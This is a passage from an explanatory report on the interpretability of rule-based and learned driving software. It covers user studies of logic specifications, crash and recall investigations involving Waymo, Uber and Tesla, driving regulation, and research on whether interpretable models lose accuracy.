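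Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three answers at random. They also tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In a safety audit, wrongly approving a rule set is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rules could permit a crash.

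Participants saw the logic as formulas, indented English text or trees, and the format varied from case to case. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all of them were short (17 to 49 symbols).

Professional auditors might do better. Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to real robots, since all the participants were new to the task and mistakes had little consequence for them. Participants who knew more about formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logic, scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Siu and colleagues also discuss earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. But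 the 13 people in their own experiment who knew formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Liking rules and feeling informed

In the interviews reported in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, several participants valued rules for showing the logic behind a system's decisions. The advantage shrank quickly as rules grew longer, and very short rules struck some people as too broad to be useful. *EUCA* recommends highlighting the clauses that apply to the current case within the full set of rules. A car's log viewer could easily do this.

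People don't always perform better with the format they prefer. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people preferred tables and also did best with them, but Siu's participants preferred English text and did no better with it.

A feeling of understanding can be just as misleading. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) had 45 people study an imaginary assistant that advised a diabetic patient to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, another saw a similar example, and the rest saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone had to predict the advice in 30 new cases and name the factor that decided it.

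The people who had seen rules were better at naming the deciding factor and felt they understood the system better than those who had seen no explanation. But they were not significantly better at predicting its advice. Across all participants, felt understanding and correct prediction were practically uncorrelated (−0.007).

In a second experiment, with 45 different people, the assistant gave wrong advice in a third of the practice cases because some of its thresholds were wrong, such as recommending more insulin above 31°C instead of 26°C. Feedback during practice gave participants a chance to learn about these errors. After practice, those who saw rules followed the assistant's advice more often than those who saw no explanation, whether or not it was right, and did not make significantly more correct decisions. The groups were small and the difference in following advice was barely statistically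 significant, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result also holds for driving, a reviewer who reads that a car needs eight seconds to pass a van may find the rule convincing without asking whether it should be ten.

### How rarely researchers test this

Siu and colleagues also searched the literature for papers that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 from 2012 to 2022. None had tested the claim by asking people other than the authors to interpret the specifications.

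*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) offers an explanation for such gaps. Researchers often equate interpretability with having rules or trees, so they see no need to study it separately. Others measure something easier. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, for instance, acknowledges that interpretability is subjective and instead measures how concise a model's explanations are. Conciseness is useful, but in the alien experiments an extra concept slowed people down far more than an extra line.

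The problem extends well beyond temporal logic. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies, published between 2017 and mid-2025, that used rules, logic or other symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common explanations, but the review calls studies with human subjects "scarce". It recommends user studies, or test procedures designed for auditors, wherever the stakes are high.

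### Letting software check the rules

Defenders of rules can reply that a computer can check a million situations so that people don't have to. An ordinary laptop can check all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 predicates in seconds. With 200 predicates there are about 10^60 combinations, too many for any computer to list, but a satisfiability solver can often still find the answer. A solver takes a yes-or-no formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that no such values exist. It rules out large groups of combinations at once, although some formulas take it far too long.

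Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the car could ever pass the van at a red light. With the original five-rule list, the car passes only if:

- no pedestrian is in the lane within 20 m,
- the light is not red,
- the lane is blocked, and
- the oncoming lane is free for eight seconds.

The engineer uses the solver to search for a situation in which all four conditions hold and the light is red. One of the conditions is that the light is not red, so the solver proves that no such situation exists. Swapping rules 2 and 3 removes that condition from the list, and the solver then immediately returns the dangerous situation, which a human reader might have missed.

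Software can also check recorded drives by computing how far a car stayed within a rule or how far it broke it. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) uses such margins for robots. A regulator could compute them for a minimum-distance rule across thousands of logs, including logs from cars with learned planners. The check would cover only the situations those cars had encountered.

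Explicit rules have the advantage that they can be checked exhaustively, even if people find them hard to read. This advantage is one of degree, because researchers also apply solvers and other formal methods to neural networks, although proofs are harder to scale there.

But a solver can check only rules that someone has written as formulas. "Never pass at a red light" is easy to formalise, but "never endanger anyone" is not, because "endanger" is one of the vague legal terms that Westhofen and colleagues could not formalise. A solver also assumes that every predicate correctly describes the road, so its proof about red lights is no help if the camera misses the light.

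Somebody still has to decide whether the list of questions covers everything that matters, which is close to the task Siu's participants found so difficult. Software could have answered their questions because capture the flag has an exact definition of winning, but there is no exact definition of safe driving.

Siu and colleagues suggest making the task easier by showing people examples of what a specification allows. A solver could supply these. An engineer could show a regulator one scene that the rules permit, with a red light, a parked van and a car pulling out to pass, and ask whether the car should do that, instead of asking whether 200 rules are safe. People handle single cases better than whole rule sets, so this might work, but Siu and colleagues leave testing it to future research.

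## What have investigations of real vehicles been able to reconstruct?

After a car has done something wrong, investigators depend on what its manufacturer recorded and is willing or required to hand over. In the United States, they have reconstructed one fatal crash almost second by second, but in two other fatal crashes the public still doesn't know which software was running.

### Waymo and the school buses

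US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned about this from the media and opened an investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

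Waymo explained the fault on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features did not cause the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

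Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the vehicles no longer prioritize keeping out of other vehicles' way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

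The violations continued on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

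By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

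In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

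### Applying the five tests

Waymo evidently keeps detailed records, since its own monitoring found the first known incident. That incident led to no collision or citation, so an ordinary crash recorder would probably have saved no data. In Austin, cameras on the bus that film passing vehicles also gave investigators evidence that did not come from Waymo.

Software versions are a less obvious part of the record. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, in the middle of the rollout, and Waymo does not state in its recall report whether that car already had the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact version running in every incident.

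None of these documents shows that an outsider has replayed a decision. Waymo reports "successful validation" of the fix without describing the tests. In its letter, NHTSA asks for video with synchronised drawings of the paths the car planned and those it predicted for other road users. These would show an investigator what the software had calculated, but establishing what it would have done in other conditions requires rerunning it with altered inputs.

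Waymo named the parts responsible, and the fault lay in how they worked together. An engineer who reviewed only the priority-vehicle features in August would have found nothing new, because the change was in prediction. The explanation also implies that either the old prediction method or a different order of priorities would have kept the car waiting.

The Austin incident is harder to explain. The NTSB has established the order of events, but it has not yet established that the worker's answer caused the car to move. Investigators could test this by replaying the stop with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car then stayed still, its decision to move depended on a predicate supplied by the worker.

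In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says that its remote workers give advice and "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". But a worker's answer about the signals can decide what the car does if the software acts on it. An auditor therefore needs to know what the worker could see on the screen and how the software used the answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo for video of remote assistance and its criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus. Senator Markey's office (2026) found "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote workers across the industry.

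The repair is the hardest part to judge from outside. A majority of incidents coming after the fix doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after it is much longer than the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the rollout. If, for illustration, 10 incidents happened in those eight weeks and 12 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.33. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

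The later incidents may also have other causes. The NTSB's account of the Austin incident does not indicate that the car calculated it was blocking the bus. The car stopped, sent a question, and moved after receiving a wrong answer. A repair can remove the fault it was meant for while a different fault causes the same dangerous behaviour. To judge the fix, NHTSA has to establish the cause of each later incident, which its query is meant to do.

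Waymo does not state in the recall report which parts its engineers wrote by hand and which they trained, so the case may not be evidence about rules. Waymo's description resembles two rules in the wrong order, and the repair resembles swapping them. The fix also took weeks at most, which would suit a small change to a rule. But Waymo could have described retraining a network in the same words.

If the priority-vehicle feature was a rule, the case shows how much a rule depends on its predicates. A change elsewhere made the predicate "blocking a priority vehicle" true in the wrong scenes, so the rule became dangerous even though nobody had edited it. If the feature was learned, engineers traced a fault to a learned component and described it in plain language. Critics and defenders of rules could each cite the case, so it doesn't clearly support either side.

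### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains a much fuller reconstruction than anyone has published about the Waymo incidents. It includes this sequence of classifications, mostly from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

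| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
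| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary until it had tracked her under the new label. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It always treated unknown objects as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

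The braking logic then made matters worse. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back planned braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it could brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a rate of change in deceleration of 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it was to sound a warning and slow down gradually, leaving further action to the human operator.

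These limits explain why the car did not brake hard. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, which was longer than the time left even without the one-second delay. Harder braking might have made the impact less severe, but Uber's design did not allow emergency braking solely to reduce the severity of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, according to the NTSB's final report.

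From 45 mph, or about 20 m/s, a car needs roughly 42 m to stop within Uber's limits. The car was still nearly 50 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle for a tenth of a second. If the software had predicted then that she would cross, it could have stopped the car in time without emergency braking.

The Tempe reconstruction does well on most of the five tests. Investigators had a detailed record and a playback from Uber of the sensor data and the car's movements. They could identify the faulty steps in prediction and braking, and they could describe the braking logic exactly, because it consisted of explicit conditions and thresholds. This is good evidence that such conditions help investigators after a crash.

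The readable rules did not prevent the crash, though. Uber's staff could have read the one-second delay and the ban on braking merely to soften an impact at any time before March 2018, but such rules are of little use to outsiders who never see them. The NTSB found that the company had an inadequate safety culture and lacked ways to assess risk, and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of self-driving cars.

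The log shows that the label changed from "vehicle" to "unknown object" to "bicycle", but not what in the lidar data produced each label. An engineer could fix the prediction step without knowing this, by keeping the tracking history when the label changes, but fixing the classifier would require a separate investigation.

Along with the software, the operator's inattention contributed to the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. An audit limited to the planner would not have revealed this inattention or Uber's decision to reduce the number of operators in each car from two to one.

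Fortune (2019) reported that Uber changed the software afterwards and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber needed to show that its repair worked for this crash, but it already knew the details, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle other scenes, such as a person pushing a shopping trolley or one who steps out from behind a parked car.

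The reconstruction also depended on Uber's cooperation. The group behind the automation report included Uber's own chief of staff for self-driving technology and an adviser from Volvo, which built the car. Investigators need companies' help because companies know their systems best, but the companies also have an interest in the investigation's outcome.

### Redacted crash reports

The public has far less information about two fatal crashes in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how two Tesla Model 3s, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live freeway lanes. Trucks hit both cars, and both drivers died. Unlike Waymo's robotaxis, these cars had driver-assistance systems, which a human driver has to supervise.

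In its reports to NHTSA, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were standing still. But it blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and the field about the system's operating area, calling them confidential business information. The news site Electrek had to match the redacted reports to the crashes.

The public reports therefore don't show why either car stopped. The software might have braked for a nonexistent obstacle or stopped because the driver no longer responded, or the car might have had a mechanical fault. The version number could have helped show whether rule-based code or a neural network was in control, since Tesla replaced much of its rule-based code with a network in 2024.

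Redactions like these keep information from the public but not from NHTSA, which can still investigate. Even if a car had a fully rule-based planner, only the manufacturer and the regulator could check a decision if the manufacturer redacted the rule that applied and the predicates that triggered it. Public auditing can therefore depend as much on what the manufacturer discloses as on how the planner is designed.

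Approval documents can be secret too. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026, then sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

### What the law requires

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to store a cause from a fixed list for some of the events it logs. A request to take over, for example, might carry the code for a planned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. These codes record why control of the car changed hands, but not why the planner chose one path over another.

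The new UN rules for fully automated driving require a recorder, but it would not capture the planner's reasons either. The manufacturer's safety case gives reasons to trust the system as a whole, but does not explain why a particular car acted as it did in a given situation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on powers of investigation. It leaves much of the detail about recording to later regulations, but it lets officials demand information and interview people. It also makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

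Even with these powers, investigators still depend on companies. Before the Act, Arnold and Perren (2022) wrote a proposal for the British government, *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, in which they expected that manufacturers would probably carry out the causal analysis even when the regulator led an investigation. They recommended a separate, independent body for serious collisions and suggested that investigators also study near misses.

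American reporting rules focus on crashes. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Companies do not have to file such a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after seeing media coverage.

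Once NHTSA is investigating, it can demand much more. In its letter to Waymo, it asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind every collision or potential traffic violation. If video and drawings of the planned paths did not make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced the decision. Failure to respond fully could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

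American law can therefore require a company to give reasons, but only when the regulator asks, and it does not require the company to build software that records them. Waymo could answer by quoting the rule that applied, if there was one, or by having engineers study the logs and write an explanation. NHTSA could check this post-hoc explanation against the planned and predicted paths, but the public could do so only if NHTSA published both the explanation and the paths.

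## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

If a car's software recorded readable reasons for its decisions, nobody would have to reconstruct them for a regulator. Many engineers still accept opaque networks because they expect readable software to perform worse. Researchers have debated this mostly outside driving, in medicine, criminal justice and public policy. The models in those fields are mostly classifiers, which sort cases into categories, such as patients who will survive and patients who won't.

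### The DARPA chart and Rudin's objection

DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off with a well-known chart in a call for research on explainable AI. The chart shows performance falling smoothly as explainability rises. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that the curve is not based on data and that neither axis has a scale. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce such a curve, since the experiment might have to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

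Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models can mislead people. An explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about 10% of decisions.

Even an explanation that always matches a model's predictions can be unfaithful to how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's predictions. Race mattered in the simpler model, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS relied on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

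This argument works against explanations that substitute a simpler model for the network, but not against rerunning the network itself with altered inputs.

Rudin also claims that opaque models are often unnecessary. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared tables of meaningful attributes, such as age or number of past arrests. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having to enter so many factors also makes mistakes more likely. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error.

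Readable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Performance improved significantly once the team interpreted the results, corrected the data and retrained the models. Most published comparisons use fixed datasets, so they don't measure this benefit.

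### What a restriction can cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without defining interpretability. They treat it as a restriction that makes a learning method choose only among the models people accept as interpretable. Because these are a subset of the models the method could otherwise produce, the best of them can never have a lower error on the training data than the best model overall, but it can have a lower error on new data.

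Suppose a model has to predict whether human drivers will pass a parked van when the oncoming lane is free for eight seconds. The simple class contains only "always passes" and "never passes". The larger class also allows an exception for vans of one colour. In 20 training cases, the drivers passed 18 times and waited twice, and only the two vans they waited behind were red. On the road, 10% of vans are red.

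| Best model in each class | Training error | Error on new data if 90% of drivers pass any van | Error on new data if 90% wait behind red vans and 90% pass the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: "always passes" | 2/20 = 10% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% |
| Larger: "passes unless the van is red" | 0% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% | 10% |

In the third column, the larger class has learned a coincidence. In the last column, the exception is real, perhaps because the fire service drives red vans, but the simple class can't express it.

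Dziugaite and colleagues split the error on new data into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is what the learning method adds when limited data lead it to pick a different model. A restriction can't reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error, so the overall result can go any of three ways:

- **Interpretability costs accuracy** when data are plentiful and every simple model misses a real pattern. If drivers do wait behind red vans, no number of extra examples will bring "always passes" below 18%.
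- **Interpretability costs nothing** when data are plentiful and some simple model is about as good as any. If colour is irrelevant, 2,000 cases will include about 200 red vans, and drivers will have passed about 180 of them. The learning method then drops the exception, and both classes reach 10%.
- **Interpretability improves accuracy** when data are scarce and the restriction keeps the method from learning a coincidence, as with the 20 cases.

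A more flexible class of models needs more data. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can fit however they are labeled. The standard upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data is roughly proportional to the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, so four times as much data halves the limit.

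In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proves within a formal framework that a more complex classifier can always improve on a simple one in both fairness and accuracy. This is compatible with the van example because the theorem shows that a better classifier exists, but a method given only 20 cases may not find it.

A readable model can also be hard to find even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs about rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules if it must write them in that form. An algorithm can learn them efficiently if it may rewrite each rule as one long list of three-way alternatives. But with 20 predicates, it has (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 alternatives to choose from, and the resulting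 list may be too long for anyone to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods that explicitly search for very compact models took significantly longer to train.

### Putting a price on simplicity

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) presents the trade-off as a curve showing the lowest error a model can reach at each level of complexity. In one example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 2.04 with neither attribute and 0.25 with both. The paper's figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best formula that uses height alone, so using one attribute instead of two raises the error by about 0.17.

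The same formula can also be more or less confusing depending on which term a reader takes in first. In the two-attribute formula, weight has a negative coefficient, although heavier children are usually older. Starting with the height term gives an intermediate model with an error of 1.13, while starting with weight gives one with an error of 4.74, which is worse than no model at all. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose measures that also count the errors of these intermediate models.

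Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, expect interpretable models to lose little accuracy on many problems. A problem often has a large "Rashomon set", meaning many different models whose errors are close to the minimum. A larger set is more likely to contain an interpretable model, but this isn't guaranteed, and somebody still has to find the model. Two models with the same average error can also fail in different situations, which would matter a great deal to a carmaker if one failed on pedestrians at night and the other on parked vans.

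Rudin and colleagues say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but argue that a model can be interpretable without being that small.

### Measured gaps

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that the statistician David Hand found simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison by Ulf Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which the best opaque method beat the best readable one by less than five percentage points on average. Whether that difference is small depends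 on how accurate the opaque model is. If it is right 90% of the time, losing five points means 15 errors in every 100 cases instead of 10.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 386 evaluations on datasets from four benchmark collections. The table gives the average accuracy of five of its models.

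| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque network, trained in advance on many tables) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (opaque combination of many decision trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TICL³ (a separate linear formula for each case) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of readable scores for the attributes) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
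| Logistic regression (one linear formula for all cases) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Logistic regression, the simplest model, trailed the best opaque one by about 6 to 11 points. TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues designed, trailed by 0.3 to 1.6 points and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations.

Interpretable models may lose more accuracy than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and scarce data tend to favour simple models. Second, TICL³ uses another model, the TabICLv2 network, to select similar past cases, and fits its formula to that network's predictions. A person can read the formula and see how each attribute affects the score, but not why the network selected those cases.

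*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller loss for KernelICL, which predicts from past cases and shows how much weight it gave each one. On 55 datasets its accuracy was 82.87%, compared with 83.33% for the opaque original. Eisenberg and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, measured gaps of 0.5 to 4.6 points between KernelICL and TabICLv2. Designers often get better results from their own method than others do, so the true loss in accuracy is probably between these figures.

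Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. Logistic regression trailed XGBoost, another opaque combination of decision trees, by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.616 on another. A neural network designed to be readable stayed within 0.064 of XGBoost on all seven.

A study's result can depend on which interpretable model it uses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no stable ranking of interpretable methods on classification tasks, so a researcher who tries only one may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, focused on generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each attribute, and found strong evidence that interpretability does not have to reduce accuracy.

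### When overall accuracy hides the difference

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models for two public-policy tasks, identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing and identifying houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best opaque and best interpretable models had overall accuracies of 88% to 89%, less than one percentage point apart. But a model that always gave the more common answer would have scored 75% to 77%.

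Tax inspectors might have time to visit only a quarter of the houses. If they visited the quarter that the best opaque model ranked highest, 85% of those houses would be expensive, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. Using the interpretable model would therefore mean 70 more unnecessary visits in every 1,000. For the students, the best opaque and interpretable models tied at 77%.

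Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model. For each model, they predicted its answer for a case and named its most important attribute. People did no better with interpretable models on either task, and found them more confusing. With a decision tree, they often named the attribute at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

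This fits the experiments in which people struggled with whole rule sets, but it is weaker evidence about auditing. Everyone saw a general ranking of the model's attributes, even for the opaque models, which could have helped them name the most important one without understanding how the model worked.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

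A less accurate rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

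The researchers could delete the rule. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell which other dangerous patterns the network had learned. They therefore decided to go ahead only with readable models, such as logistic regression, even though these were less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model with a few added terms for pairs of attributes. On data from 14,199 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and a person could remove it by setting one term to zero. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspect is also due to early or aggressive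 treatment.

The asthma case also shows why measured accuracy can be the wrong target. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on the test. Correcting the model could lower its score while making it safer.

### From tables to traffic

Nearly all of these comparisons used tables with meaningful columns. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on data such as camera images, where a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. For these data, they recommend networks with interpretable parts, such as ones that compare regions of an image with stored examples, and cite several that lost no accuracy. They also want self-driving cars to be interpretable even if the cars are very reliable, because a vision failure could otherwise cause a crash that nobody can explain.

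The results on tabular data are most relevant to the planner in a modular car, because its input resembles a table, and least relevant to an end-to-end model.

Restricting a model can help most when data are scarce. Driving data are abundant for ordinary traffic but scarce for unusual scenes, such as police tape across a street. Garouani and colleagues tested a related idea by building rules into a neural network that finds boundaries in DNA sequences. When they trained it on 30% of the data, correct rules raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. When they trained it on 70%, correct rules added only 0.3 points, and wrong rules lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 92.4%. An engineer who writes a rule for a scene that no car has recorded may have no data to test it.

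Recorded driving can also mislead a model in the way the hospital data did. Drivers slow down near schools, so a model that predicts collisions from recordings might learn that schools make a road safer. A planner that relied on this prediction might then not slow down near schools. An engineer could find and remove the error in a model with a separate term for schools, but it would be much harder to find in a network that works from images.

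Finally, the theory assumes that every case is an independent draw from the same source. Driving violates this assumption because a car's action changes the next scene, whereas a model's prediction for one patient doesn't change who the next patient is. Suppose that planner A makes a mistake in 1% of decisions on recordings of good drivers, and planner B in 2%. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 decisions is 1 − 0.99^50 = 39% for A and 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% for B.

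Planner B could still be safer. After drifting towards the centre line, B might steer back at once, while A might drift further because it has never encountered that position. Good drivers rarely get into such positions, so a test on their recordings would favour A. Researchers have to let both planners drive, at least in simulation, to find out which is better.

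## Do rule-based planners drive worse than learned ones?

In simulations of ordinary traffic, the best rule-based planners score about as well as the best learned planners, and better than networks trained only to imitate human drivers. Rule-based planners can do much worse where a car has to negotiate with other drivers, and the most frequently tested one tends to get stuck in unfamiliar cities. How well these results apply to real roads depends on how the simulator scores a drive.

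### How nuPlan scores a drive

Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes its test scenes, which each start from a recorded moment and run for 15 seconds. The planner receives the positions and speeds of the recorded road users and a detailed map, so it can't fail because a camera missed something.

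Simulated traffic can be non-reactive or reactive. Non-reactive vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, so if the car brakes where the human driver didn't, the vehicle behind may run into it. Reactive vehicles follow a simple formula that slows them down for whatever is ahead.

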